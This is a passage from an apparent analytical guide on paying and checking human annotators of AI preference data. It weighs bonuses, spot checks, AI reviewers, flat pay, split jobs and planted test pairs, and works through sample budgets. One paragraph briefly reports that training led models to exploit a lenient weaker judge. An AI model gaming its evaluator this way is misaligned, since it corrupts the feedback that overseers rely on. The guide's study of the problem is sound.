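It would be better to send the disagreements to a reviewer who will check the facts. In this example, that reviewer would see 48% of the misleading pairs, but not the 51% on which every annotator was wrong, so the buyer would still have to check a random sample of the unanimous pairs. For a poem or a joke, the reviewer may find no mistake to correct, and the disagreement is then worth keeping as a record of differing tastes.

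### How large a bonus a spot check needs

Suppose a reviewer checks a share q of the items and the annotator earns a bonus R for each checked label that is right. Careful work costs the annotator c dollars an item and raises the chance of being right from pl to ph. On average, careful work earns q·R·ph − c in addition to any fixed pay, and careless work earns q·R·pl. Being careful pays if

q·R·(ph − pl) ≥ c

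This is a simple case of a condition in Gao and colleagues' paper. In the examples below, checking whether an item is true costs $3 of the annotator's time and raises accuracy from 55% to 90%. Checking its format costs 25 cents and raises accuracy by 45 points.

| Quality | Cost to the annotator | Gain in accuracy | Bonus if 5% of items are checked | Bonus if 25% are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
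| Truth | $3.00 | 35 points | $171 | $34 |
| Format | $0.25 | 45 points | $11 | $2.20 |

A buyer who offers a single $50 bonus for labels that pass review, and checks 5% of them, will get good formatting. If reviewers judge format, care is worth about $1.12 an item to the annotator and costs 25 cents. If they judge truth, care is worth 88 cents and costs $3. The bonus is therefore too small to make care about truth worthwhile, even if the buyer sincerely intends to reward it.

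Checking fewer items saves the buyer money on reviewers but not on bonuses. At either rate in the table, an annotator who checks the facts earns an average bonus of $7.71 an item, and one who doesn't earns $4.71. But checking fewer items also makes the annotator's income less predictable. An annotator who dislikes risk would want extra pay for that, and one who can't count on still having the job next week may not wait for a $171 bonus that comes up once in 20 items.

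However, the formula gives the buyer a reason to check less and promise more. In the model of random inspections that Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues present in *Clause for Concern*, the buyer can always cut costs further by making the payment larger and the inspection rarer, so in general there is no best contract. One way to restore a best contract is to require that an item never earn more after an inspection than it would have earned without one.

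Under that rule, a check can only reduce the annotator's pay, and by no more than the price of the item. If a label pays $12 and an annotator forfeits all of it for a wrong answer, the buyer has to check 71% of labels to make a $3 truth check worthwhile for the annotator. If the label pays less than $8.57, even checking every label isn't enough. Platforms can increase the penalty by threatening suspension, but at a 5% check rate the careful annotator, who is wrong on one item in ten, would fail a check about every 200 items, so careful people would regularly lose the job if a single failure ended it.

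The formula also assumes that annotators know the terms, but the union survey found that the standards are often unclear. Annotators who don't know how often anyone checks their work, or what counts as a failure, have to guess at q and R, and a bonus they don't know about can't motivate them.

### AI reviewers

If a reviewer can check twice as many items for the same money, the necessary bonus falls by half. This makes AI review attractive if it can judge the qualities that are hard to check.

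Jain and colleagues' results suggest that, for factual claims, it is better to have AI find the evidence and a person decide the verdict. A buyer could have the AI gather sources before a reviewer sees an item, then hide the AI's opinion until the reviewer has recorded their own.

Some qualities can't be looked up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Unlike a filter, discussion gives someone who has noticed a flaw the chance to persuade the others. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the resulting labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, and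 random guessing would match 50%. With only 92 pairs, luck alone can easily move a score by ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

The human judgments used as the standard have limits too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. Both might do better with more time. The labels also record what researchers prefer, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed.

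A weak reviewer makes a bonus much more expensive. If the reviewer is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, the gain from careful work that shows up in its verdicts shrinks from ph − pl to

(2a − 1)·(ph − pl)

The next table applies this to the $3 truth check. Its two accuracy figures come from TASTE and are only examples, since judging research proposals is a different task.

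| Reviewer's accuracy | Visible gain from careful work | Bonus if 25% of items are checked | Bonus if every item is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 points | $34 | $8.57 |
| 77% | 18.9 points | $63 | $16 |
| 60% | 7 points | $171 | $43 |
| 50% | 0 points | No bonus works | No bonus works |

An AI reviewer that is right 60% of the time might be cheap enough to check every item. But with a $43 bonus, an annotator who checks the facts would collect about $25 an item and one who doesn't would collect about $22, so most of the bonus money would be paid whether or not the annotator checked.

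The problem gets worse if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the annotator. An AI reviewer that favours confident answers will agree more often with annotators who also favour them, so careful work may lower an annotator's score. No bonus can fix this, because a larger bonus only strengthens the incentive to judge answers by their tone. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, training led models to exploit this kind of leniency in the weaker judge, and annotators who see their own scores could probably learn to do the same.

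Buyers can measure the accuracy of a reviewer, human or AI, before relying on it. The reviewer judges a few hundred labels for which someone has already established the facts, including many where the wrong answer looks better. If accuracy on those is near 50%, the reviewer may still be useful for checking format, but its judgments about truth shouldn't affect anyone's pay.

### Annotators who use AI themselves

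Annotators can also ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice. NVIDIA banned AI tools, but a ban is hard to enforce on someone who can switch off the monitoring software, as Dzieza's retail specialist did. Her account alone doesn't show how common this is.

Most of the checks in this section would probably miss an annotator who relies on a chatbot. A chatbot will usually make the same choice twice, so its user does well on repeated items. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another and earn peer-prediction payments for it. If a reward model picked the gold questions, another model is likely to get them right. An AI reviewer may be the same model that the annotator asked.

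Polish is also a poor guide to the quality of written work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six language models with papers that researchers later published. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and lagged furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judges an annotator's justification by how well it reads is therefore judging it by what chatbots do best.

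A chatbot's label adds no human judgement to correct the model's mistakes, though it may well be more accurate than a hurried annotator's. The buyer could also have got it directly for a fraction of a cent. If the buyer is training a similar model, the labels will tend to confirm the mistakes that model already makes.

A buyer can tell which annotators add something by testing them on items that chatbots get wrong. To find these items, the buyer can run several current models on pairs whose facts an expert has established and keep the pairs they get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam showed why an expert has to recheck the official answers to such items. The buyer also has to replace the items as models improve, so these gold questions are a recurring expense.

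## How to pay and divide the work when checks fall short

Even a buyer who keeps renewing good gold questions can verify only a small part of what annotators do. For the rest, the buyer can change what annotators are paid for, who does which job, and what else annotators could be doing in the same hours. Economists have analysed several such designs and tried some on teachers, loan officers and farm advisers. How far the results apply to annotators is a matter of judgement.

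### Flat pay and careful selection

Flat pay removes the reward that draws effort toward format, and Proposition 1 gave conditions under which no bonus can improve on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider who owns the results in their Proposition 2. A worker divides his time between producing output, which the firm can measure, and looking after an asset whose value nobody can measure at the time, such as customers' goodwill. The firm owns the asset if the worker is an employee, but an independent contractor owns it himself and so gains or loses as its value changes.

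Suppose a job is worth most when the worker both produces output and looks after the asset he uses. The best contract for an employee, who doesn't own the asset, then always pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for output would lead him to neglect the asset. A contractor owns the asset and already has a reason to look after it, so he also needs a strong reward for output. Employment becomes the better arrangement as the worker's dislike of risk grows, or as output and the asset's value become noisier.

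Fast food fits this pattern. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

Many annotators are contractors paid by the piece, but they own neither the dataset nor the model, so they have no stake in what their work is worth later. A buyer could correct this imbalance by paying a flat wage, as Anthropic did when it paid its Upwork red-teamers by the hour. Or the buyer could give annotators something to own, such as a record of their audited accuracy that they can show to other buyers. The record would help only if the audits checked for truth and annotators expected to look for similar work again.

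Critics of flat pay usually object that it invites idleness, and they are partly right. The Chinese factory workers on hourly wages sped up when they could earn a bonus, so they had been working below their fastest pace, although their defect rate also rose. A buyer can watch for idleness, as the academic project MMVU did by having annotators record their screens, but a recording mostly shows that someone was there. VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring*, a summary of research on Chinese workers, recommends monitoring to improve quality but warns that it makes workers harder to keep.

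The other answer to idleness is to hire people who would take care anyway, though their CVs may not identify them. *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay* (Brown and Andrabi, 2020) cites research in which experience, college grades, credentials and interview scores explained less than 5% of the variation in how much teachers raised test scores. A buyer would probably learn more from a paid trial on items whose facts a specialist has already established.

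Flat pay also affects who wants the job. Brown and Andrabi asked 2,480 teachers at a private school chain in Pakistan to choose between a flat raise and one that depended on performance. The chain honoured the choices in a random subset of schools, so teachers had a reason to choose carefully. Those who chose performance pay were better at raising test scores. The choice predicted this ability three times as well as everything the schools knew about a teacher, including the principal's opinion.

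When the chain introduced performance pay at randomly chosen schools in Pakistan, good teachers tended to move there and weaker ones tended to leave. This sorting was four times as strong where the nearest other school offered the opposite contract. The teachers who had wanted performance pay also responded to it nearly nine times as strongly as the others, and were much less likely to distort their teaching in response. A buyer who offers only flat pay may therefore lose some of the best annotators, perhaps quickly, since they can change platforms without moving house.

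But a bonus attracts people who are good at whatever it measures. The bonus the Pakistani teachers chose tracked learning reasonably well, whereas a bonus for tidy justifications would attract annotators who are good at writing them.

### Letting a supervisor judge the whole job

An expert who knows the work can reward qualities that a formula leaves out. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) tested this in about 230 schools in Pakistan. One group of schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. In a second group, the raise ranged from 0 to 10% and depended on a rating by the teacher's manager, usually the principal or vice-principal. In a third, it depended on how much the teacher's pupils had improved in tests. Both performance schemes ranked teachers within their school and used the same scale of raises, so they differed only in how they measured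 performance.

Managers could choose what to reward, but had to give each teacher four to ten criteria in advance. These included improving pupils' spoken English and helping to plan an after-school event.

Both kinds of performance raise improved test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the flat raise. Pupils did as well on questions from international tests, which teachers could not have drilled. So managers achieved the same gain without paying for scores directly.

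Teachers responded differently to raises based on test scores and raises based on managers' ratings. Andrabi and Brown recorded 6,800 hours of lessons and had reviewers grade them on a standard 7-point scale. Teaching quality fell by 0.07 points under test-based raises and did not noticeably change under managers' ratings. Test preparation took up 0.76 minutes of a 20-minute observation under test-based raises, compared with 0.14 minutes under the flat raise. Teachers rated by their managers came to work about 6 more days than the flat-raise group's 145, but did not work more hours overall.

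The researchers also surveyed pupils on qualities the tests missed, such as love of learning, ethical behaviour and inquisitiveness. Pupils whose teachers received test-based raises scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of these qualities than pupils whose teachers' raises depended on managers' ratings. The difference is only marginally significant, and neither group differed significantly from the flat-raise group. The trial gives some evidence that managers' judgement protects these qualities better than test-based pay does, but much weaker evidence that test-based pay harms them compared with a flat raise.

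The trial's registry entry is another reason to be cautious about borderline results. Andrabi and Brown (2019), in *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers*, registered their plan after the incentives had ended, when they had already looked at mid-year grades and classroom videos. The entry also describes a different design, with raises of up to 15% and some randomisation within schools.

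These managers knew a lot about the people they rated. They spent about a third of their time overseeing staff and watched each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do. When they rated hypothetical teachers, they gave pupils' progress about twice the weight of attendance or classroom discipline. The manager-based raise had no effect on test scores in the fifth of cases where teachers considered their manager's ratings least accurate. A supervisor of annotators who sees only a dashboard of speeds and rejected items would probably be in the same position as those lowest-rated managers. To judge whether annotators got the facts right, the supervisor has to look up some of the same claims.

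Andrabi and Brown found little sign of favouritism. Teachers were no more likely to call managers' ratings unfair than to call test-based raises unfair, and managers did not give fictional teachers lower marks when they had women's names. Neither check would catch every kind of bias, and favouritism did appear in another trial in Pakistan.

That trial, reported in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026), covered agricultural advisers in 131 subdistricts of Punjab. Some supervisors awarded bonuses at their own discretion, and others did so under light oversight. Oversight reduced favouritism and led to larger yield gains for marginalised farmers. A third group of advisers earned bonuses based on digital records of their activity, and they responded mainly by revisiting the same farmers. An annotator paid for activity might similarly keep choosing familiar items.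 However, meetings with farmers grew longer in all three groups, so there was no sign that advisers were rushing them.

Letting annotators choose who is rewarded would save supervisors' time. However, *Power to the Personnel?* (Kala and McKelway, 2026) compared having managers choose with having workers vote, and found that the winners under voting tended to be people likely to share the reward with colleagues who voted for them. Having managers choose also had a drawback, because workers then talked to each other less about their work.

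A buyer can copy the Pakistani raises without copying the ranking. *Rethinking worker motivation* (Asri and Asri, 2026) reports that bonuses for top performers and negative feedback both reduced productivity in a large online experiment. A supervisor could instead judge each annotator against a written standard. The academic project MRMR did something similar, letting a validator's opinion change hourly pay by about 10%. The main drawback is the expert time required, so this design suits a team of twenty specialists better than thousands of people who never speak to a supervisor.

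### Giving truth and format to different people

If a bonus for format draws effort away from fact-checking, a buyer can give the two jobs to different annotators. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this option with two equally able workers who share many small tasks. Each worker can move attention freely between his tasks, so an extra minute has to earn him the same on all of them. If some of his tasks are measured precisely and others noisily, the firm must tie his pay equally tightly to both kinds of measure.

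According to Proposition 6, if the two workers have different workloads, one should get all the hardest-to-monitor tasks and the other all the easiest. Here, how hard a task is to monitor means the noise in its measure, relative to how strongly the measure responds to effort, divided by the attention the task needs. According to Proposition 7, unequal workloads are best, and the worker with the hard-to-monitor tasks should get less work and a weaker bonus.

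In an invented example, eight tasks need an hour each. Four concern format, measured with a noise of 1, and four concern truth, measured with a noise of 9. Working t hours costs an annotator t²/2 dollars in effort, so the rate must be t dollars to get t hours of work. The risk in each task costs ½ × 0.1 × rate² × noise.

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
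| 4 tasks of any kind | The other 4 tasks | $16.00 | $32.00 | $48.00 |
| 3 truth tasks | 1 truth task and 4 format tasks | $17.00 | $28.40 | $45.40 |
| 3 format tasks | 1 format task and 4 truth tasks | $17.00 | $47.60 | $64.60 |

The second arrangement is cheapest because annotator 1, who has the noisy tasks, works at a rate of $3 instead of $4, but it saves only about 5%. Separating the tasks matters more when the buyer can't measure truth at all. One annotator can then check facts for flat pay while another earns a piece rate for formatting, so the piece rate doesn't draw effort away from fact-checking.

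Judging truth separately from format is easiest when a claim makes sense on its own. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people researched single sentences taken from chatbot answers. A buyer could send a pharmacist the sentence about lisinopril as plain text, without the table that made the wrong answer look better, and ask for a verdict and a source. A second annotator would check the layout or write the justification, and the buyer would combine the results by a fixed rule.

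Other judgements are harder to divide. Whether a dose is safe depends on the patient, so the pharmacist may need to read the whole conversation. Someone also has to decide whether a small error outweighs a much clearer explanation, and a fixed rule may give the wrong result. In a tutor's hint, the wording is hard to judge separately from the teaching. A formatting task that helps with fact-checking, such as quoting a source, should stay with the fact-checker.

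Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that a worker may always be able to trade care for speed. A pharmacist paid per verdict can still stop at the first search result, even if someone else does all the formatting. The fact-checking job therefore needs flat pay or a good check of its own.

Separate jobs also mean that two people have to open each item, and that one may misunderstand what the other recorded.

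### Removing better-paid distractions

An annotator with an open queue of easy, well-paid items has a reason to rush a difficult one, even if it pays a flat rate. The buyer can improve the reward for difficult work or take away the easy items. Holmstrom and Milgrom work out when to take away the alternative. They assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than limit it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal calls more easily than a limit of 2% of the day.

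Suppose an hour of careful fact-checking is worth $30 to the buyer, and the annotator earns *a* dollars of performance pay for it. During the same shift, he can rate jokes on another queue. He rates the best-paid jokes first, so *t* hours of rating earn him 40*t* − 5*t*² dollars. He moves time to jokes until the pay there falls to *a* dollars an hour, which happens at *t* = (40 − *a*)/10. In the model, his total working time depends only on *a*, so each hour he spends on jokes takes an hour from fact-checking.

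| Performance pay per hour of fact-checking | Hours on jokes | Value of those hours to the annotator | Value if he had checked facts | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1.5 | $48.75 | $45 | Allow jokes |
| $10 | 3 | $75 | $90 | Ban jokes |
| $0 (flat pay) | 4 | $80 | $120 | Ban jokes |

The best rule changes at $20. In general, the employer should ban more side activities as performance pay in the main job gets weaker (Proposition 3). The employer should ban even a valuable side activity if people would spend too long on it.

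Proposition 4 connects this to measurement. The best performance pay is

a = p / (1 + r·s²/m)

Here p is the value of an hour in the main job, r is the worker's dislike of risk, s² is the noise in the measure, and m is how many more hours of the main job an extra dollar of pay brings. As the main job gets harder to measure, the best rate falls, and the buyer should prohibit more side activities. Flat pay for fact-checking therefore works best if the buyer also closes the easy queue during fact-checking shifts.

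The evidence for this design is indirect. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products. But they also use this finding to support Proposition 2, since an employee's goodwill with customers belongs to the firm. The finding fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

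Unlike Google's ban on skipping prompts, closing a queue doesn't force annotators to judge things they don't understand, as long as the remaining items suit them.

A buyer can close its own queues but can't see what an annotator does on another platform. Banning all outside work would be harsh on people who don't know how many hours they will get next week. A fairer rule would ban it only during hours the buyer pays for, including time spent waiting for tasks.

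### Paying for what comes to light later

Some errors are expensive to find now but show up on their own in a few months, for instance when a colleague has to update a program. A buyer can hold a bonus until then. Banks face much the same problem, because a loan officer approves an application in minutes and the bank learns much later whether the borrower repays.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had experienced Indian loan officers make 14,675 decisions on real applications under different kinds of pay. Officers who earned a commission for each loan approved more loans of lower quality, which cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. Pay that rewarded good loans and penalised defaults made officers screen more carefully and raised profit per loan by up to 3.5%. Both figures are relative to a weaker bonus for loans that performed well.

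Paying the bonus three months late reduced the officers' screening effort by 5% to 14%, and the quality of their loans fell by less. The delay also reduced the harm from commissions. Delaying pay seems to weaken whatever incentive it applies to, so a buyer should do it only when waiting allows a better measure of the work. Losing a tenth of the effort may be worthwhile if the alternative is an immediate bonus for formatting.

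Annotators may discount a late bonus more heavily than bank employees do, because their projects can end before the bonus is due. Katya's project at Mercor, for example, lasted about a week. Someone who sees only a 50% chance of collecting needs twice the bonus for the same incentive. The buyer can reduce this problem by setting the money aside at the start, naming a payment date, and paying people even if their project has ended.

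Buyers should pay any bonus later, on top of a wage paid on time, rather than pay it immediately and take it back if errors appear. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) tested prepaid sales bonuses at 294 car dealerships, which had to return the money if they missed their targets. The estimates are somewhat imprecise but strongly suggest that prepayment did harm. For an annotator on $15 an hour, returning money already spent on rent would also be a serious hardship.

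Cole and colleagues also found that loan officers with a strong incentive to approve loans gave applications better risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the loans' real quality. Annotators on a piece rate may likewise overstate how sure they are of their labels, so a buyer shouldn't use their stated confidence to decide which labels to check.

### Keeping part of the scoring secret

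In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't predict which ones the examiners would test. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer work out when similar secrecy helps an employer. They assume the employer can measure two qualities, wants a balance of both, and can't split the job between two people.

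Suppose some annotators are pharmacists, who find looking up a dose easier than polishing a paragraph, and others are copywriters, who find the reverse. The buyer can't tell them apart. If accuracy and polish pay the same, each annotator does only the easier one. Paying more for accuracy might persuade the copywriters to do both, but the pharmacists would then only look up doses. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because each group prefers the contract that pays more for what it already finds easy.

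The proposed solution is a lottery. The buyer publishes two formulas, one that rewards mainly format and one that rewards mainly truth, and picks one at random after the work is done. An annotator who dislikes risk then has a reason to do some of each. In the simplest case, where each formula rewards only one quality, the gap between the hours he spends on the two is

ln(λ) / (r·b)

Here λ is how much more effort an hour on the harder quality takes him, r is his dislike of risk, and b is the bonus per hour of measured work.

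A copywriter with a λ of 1.2 is guaranteed a bonus of $10 an hour for work on either format or truth. He spends 10 hours a week on format and none on truth. The buyer then offers $22 an hour for only one of the two, chosen by a coin toss on Friday. If he still works only on format, he gets either $220 or nothing. If r is 0.01, he spends about 5 hours on format and 4.2 on truth, and gets either $110 or $92. If r is 0.002, he minds the gamble less and spends 6.8 hours on format and 2.7 on truth.

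But the lottery looks like the wrong choice for most annotation. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract is better whenever the employer knows which quality the worker finds easier. Buyers usually know this, because most annotators find formatting easier than fact-checking. Paying the copywriter $10 an hour for formatting and $12 for fact-checking would make the two equally attractive, so he could follow an instruction to divide his time evenly.

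The lottery also depends on each toss having a noticeable effect on pay. If the buyer tosses a coin for each of 1,000 labels, the wins and losses average out, and the annotator can go back to focusing on formatting with a nearly certain income. A weekly toss keeps the incentive but makes income less certain for someone who may need it for rent. Ederer and colleagues show that a lottery always exposes the worker to more risk than a published contract that produces the same total effort, so an employer has to pay more to keep people willing to work.

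In the lottery, the buyer needs to hide only the result of the toss, and can publish both formulas and the odds. Many annotators already find their vendors' standards unclear and might reasonably object to any more secrecy. Hiding the criteria would also defeat the purpose, because an annotator can't put effort into a quality he doesn't know the buyer wants.

Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who sees the work first and then picks a pay formula. In theory this serves the employer at least as well as choosing the formula by coin toss, because workers expect the employer to pick whichever formula pays them less. Annotators who have had work rejected without a reason would probably see this as similar treatment. A buyer who wants to use secrecy fairly should let an outside party draw the formula at random, publish the results afterwards, and never use the hidden score to suspend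 anyone.

### Choosing a design

Several of these designs work better together. A buyer might pay specialists a flat rate to check claims, close the easy queue during their shifts, and have a supervisor repeat some of their searches and decide whose contracts to renew.

| Design | When it fits | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay with selection | Annotators take care without a bonus, and truth is too expensive to measure | Some lost effort, and strong performers may leave | The vendor still suspends people for slow or untidy work |
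| Supervisor's judgement | A small team whose supervisor knows the subject and often sees the work | Expert time | The supervisor has favourites, or judges from a dashboard |
| Separate jobs | Annotators can check claims apart from the rest of the answer | Two people handle each item | Fact-checkers on a piece rate still trade care for speed |
| Fewer competing rewards | Annotators can switch to easier paid work during the same hours | Lost income, unless the buyer pays for waiting | Annotators switch to another platform |
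| Later bonus | Errors surface within months, and the buyer guarantees payment | Less effort than an immediate bonus would bring | Annotators don't expect to collect |
| Lottery between published formulas | The buyer can measure both qualities but doesn't know which one each annotator finds easier | Less predictable income | Many small draws average out, or annotators stop trusting the buyer |

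## A worked contract and the tests that show drift

Suppose a buyer wants 10,000 preference pairs for a general chatbot, and in 2,000 of them the better answer depends on a fact that annotators would have to look up. The buyer starts by listing the qualities the labels should reward and what it costs to check each one. The prices in this example are illustrative.

| Quality | How to check a label | Cost per check |
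|---|---|---|
| The answer keeps to the requested format | A few lines of code | Almost nothing |
| The answer is clear and suits the user | The same annotator judges the pair again later | $5 |
| The answer's claims are true | A specialist on $120 an hour looks them up for ten minutes | $20 |
| The advice turns out well | Someone follows users for months | Too slow for a six-week contract |

The contract can't cover the last quality. The buyer should record that, so that nobody later treats the labels as evidence of long-term help.

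### Separating the hard pairs

A pair counts as hard here if its two answers make different factual claims and the choice between them depends on which claim is right. A language model can sort the pairs first, and a specialist can then check a sample from each group for mistakes.

A model's confidence about which answer will win is less useful for sorting. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) studied preferences for spoken answers. One person's rating matched the whole panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts when AI ratings of the answers were furthest apart, but on only 49–52% when they were closest. A buyer could use such ratings to decide which pairs need several annotators. But an AI judge may rate a confident falsehood far above a plain truth, and the large gap between the ratings would make that pair look easy.

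People may not need to label all 8,000 easy pairs. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on human preference data with models trained on machine-made data. Machine-made pairs cost one or two cents each, and human data never did better at equal cost. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models overtook their best machine-trained versions on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. The study scored models by how often another language model preferred their answers, which might not reveal a loss of truthfulness. The results support saving human effort for hard pairs more than they support doing without it.

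The hard pairs go to annotators who do nothing else during those shifts. Their instructions can borrow from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), where annotators judged correctness first and considered length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't judge. Those annotators had a reference answer, but the ones in this example have to find the facts themselves.

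### Checks, pay and the budget

The buyer can afford 500 expert checks. Spread evenly over the job, they would cover 5% of all pairs, including about 100 hard ones. If the expert checked only hard pairs, they would cover 25% of those.

The difference affects how large the bonus must be. In the earlier example, looking up the facts costs an annotator $3 of time and raises accuracy from 55% to 90%. To make that worthwhile, the bonus for each checked label that is correct has to be $34.29 if experts check 25% of the labels, and $171.43 if they check 5%. Paying the larger bonus on 90% of 500 checks would cost about $77,000 across the whole job.

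| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 × $5 | $50,000 |
| Expert checks of hard pairs | 500 × $20 | $10,000 |
| Bonuses for the 90% of checks passed | 450 × $34.29 | $15,430 |
| Test pairs that never affect pay | 580 × ($20 to write + $5 to label) | $14,500 |
| **Total** | | **$89,930** |

Money left over for bonuses would be a bad sign. If annotators guessed and passed only 55% of the checks, bonuses would total about $9,400.

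Five dollars a label is generous by published standards. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 for labour, based on Anthropic's red-teaming payments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 to 70 cents a pair, for pairs that took between ten seconds and five minutes. But at $15 an hour, $5 pays for 20 minutes, and hard pairs may need most of that. Butenko, in *Modeling human preference*, describes a project where annotators judged five qualities, explained each choice and gave sources for their fact-checks. Each pair took 10 to 15 minutes on average.

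The $3 cost also depends on valuing the annotator's 12 minutes of searching at $15 an hour. If she could always open another $5 pair and finish it in five minutes, those 12 minutes would cost her $12 in lost pay, and the bonus would have to be four times as large. The buyer should therefore assign a fixed batch of hard pairs to each shift and close the other queues.

Annotators also need a way to say that they can't judge a pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) advises buyers to offer that option, track its use and not penalise it. But a bonus for correct labels penalises it automatically, because a guess on a hard pair earns an average bonus of $4.71 and "cannot judge" earns none. Paying $18.86 whenever a checked label says "cannot judge" would make it worth as much as a guess. Careful work would then also be worth $4.71 after its $3 cost,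 so the buyer needs a bonus somewhat above the minimum to make careful work the best choice.

For the easy pairs, code can check the format and hidden repeats can catch random clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of the easy pairs would add $2,000 to the budget. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

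### Planted pairs

Each of the 580 planted test pairs sets a confident false answer beside a plain true one. In one example, a user asks how to store unopened insulin. The false answer has a heading and a neat table, and assures the user that insulin keeps in a cupboard until its expiry date. The true answer says in one sentence to keep it in the fridge at 2 to 8 °C. The false answers are the confident ones because Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers miss more errors in assertive texts.

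Unlike gold questions, planted pairs never affect pay or anyone's chance of further work. They serve the same purpose as the charity's unrewarded exams in Kenya. The buyer shouldn't tell the vendor which pairs are planted, because the vendor could then coach its annotators.

Planted pairs would make up 22% of the hard pool, so annotators might notice a pattern. If the more confident answer is right in 60% of the ordinary hard pairs, adding the planted ones lowers that to about 47%. Always choosing the plainer answer would then be only slightly better than tossing a coin. With many more planted pairs, choosing the plainer answer would become a useful shortcut.

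In the closest published experiment, from *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 Mechanical Turk workers each saw five pairs of ChatGPT answers and knew which answer in each pair was false. The false answer was confident, while the other expressed uncertainty about knowing the answer. The workers chose the false answer 69.6% of the time. In another experiment, participants had to judge afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the false answer 68% of the time.

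Those participants chose what they liked and were not told to put truth first. Even so, an annotator who fails a planted pair may know the facts and still prefer the false answer. After the project ends, the buyer can pay some annotators to identify the true answer in the pairs they got wrong. If they can do this without looking it up, the instructions need more attention than the bonus.

### Comparing two contracts

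To find out whether the bonus improves the labels, the buyer randomly assigns half the annotators in the hard pool to receive it. The other half get its average value, $7.71, as flat pay on every hard pair, so careful annotators in both groups expect the same income. Experts check 250 labels from each group, but the results affect pay only in the bonus group.

Planted pairs have to pay the same as other hard pairs, so each one in the flat group pays the extra $7.71. In the bonus group, experts now check only 250 of the 1,290 hard pairs that annotators see, so the bonus has to rise from $34.29 to $44.23 to keep the incentive the same. Together these changes add about $4,500, bringing the total to about $94,400.

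Both groups should work for the same vendor during the same weeks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared working conditions may push many annotators' judgements in the same direction. If one contract ran at a calm vendor and the other at a stressful one, the buyer couldn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of the vendor.

### How many judgements the test needs

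Suppose annotators get 80% of planted pairs right under one contract, and the buyer wants to notice if the other contract lowers that to 70%. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the contracts are equally good, and should detect a real ten-point fall 80% of the time. The number of judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

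The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.7,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

so the two groups need 580 between them. With that many, an observed gap of about 7 points or more is statistically significant.

The formula assumes that each judgement is independent, as if 580 different people each saw one planted pair. An annotator who trusts confident answers will probably fail most of her planted pairs, so her tenth failure adds little to the first nine. If each annotator judges m planted pairs, the buyer has to multiply n by

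1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each annotator gets either everything right or everything wrong. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1. A buyer would have to estimate the real figure from a pilot.

| Planted pairs per annotator | Judgements per group | Annotators per group | Cost at $25 a judgement |
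|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 | $14,500 |
| 5 | 406 | 82 | $20,300 |
| 10 | 551 | 56 | $27,550 |
| 20 | 841 | 43 | $42,050 |

Showing both groups the same pairs means writing half as many, which cuts the cost from $27,550 to $16,530 at ten pairs per annotator. It also prevents either group from getting easier questions by chance.

Spreading the work across many annotators makes the planted-pair test cheaper but hidden repeats less useful. If 5% of an annotator's pairs are repeats, he has to label 300 to 400 pairs before the buyer has 15 or 20 repeats from him. The buyer can avoid this trade-off by hiring separate groups for the easy and hard pairs.

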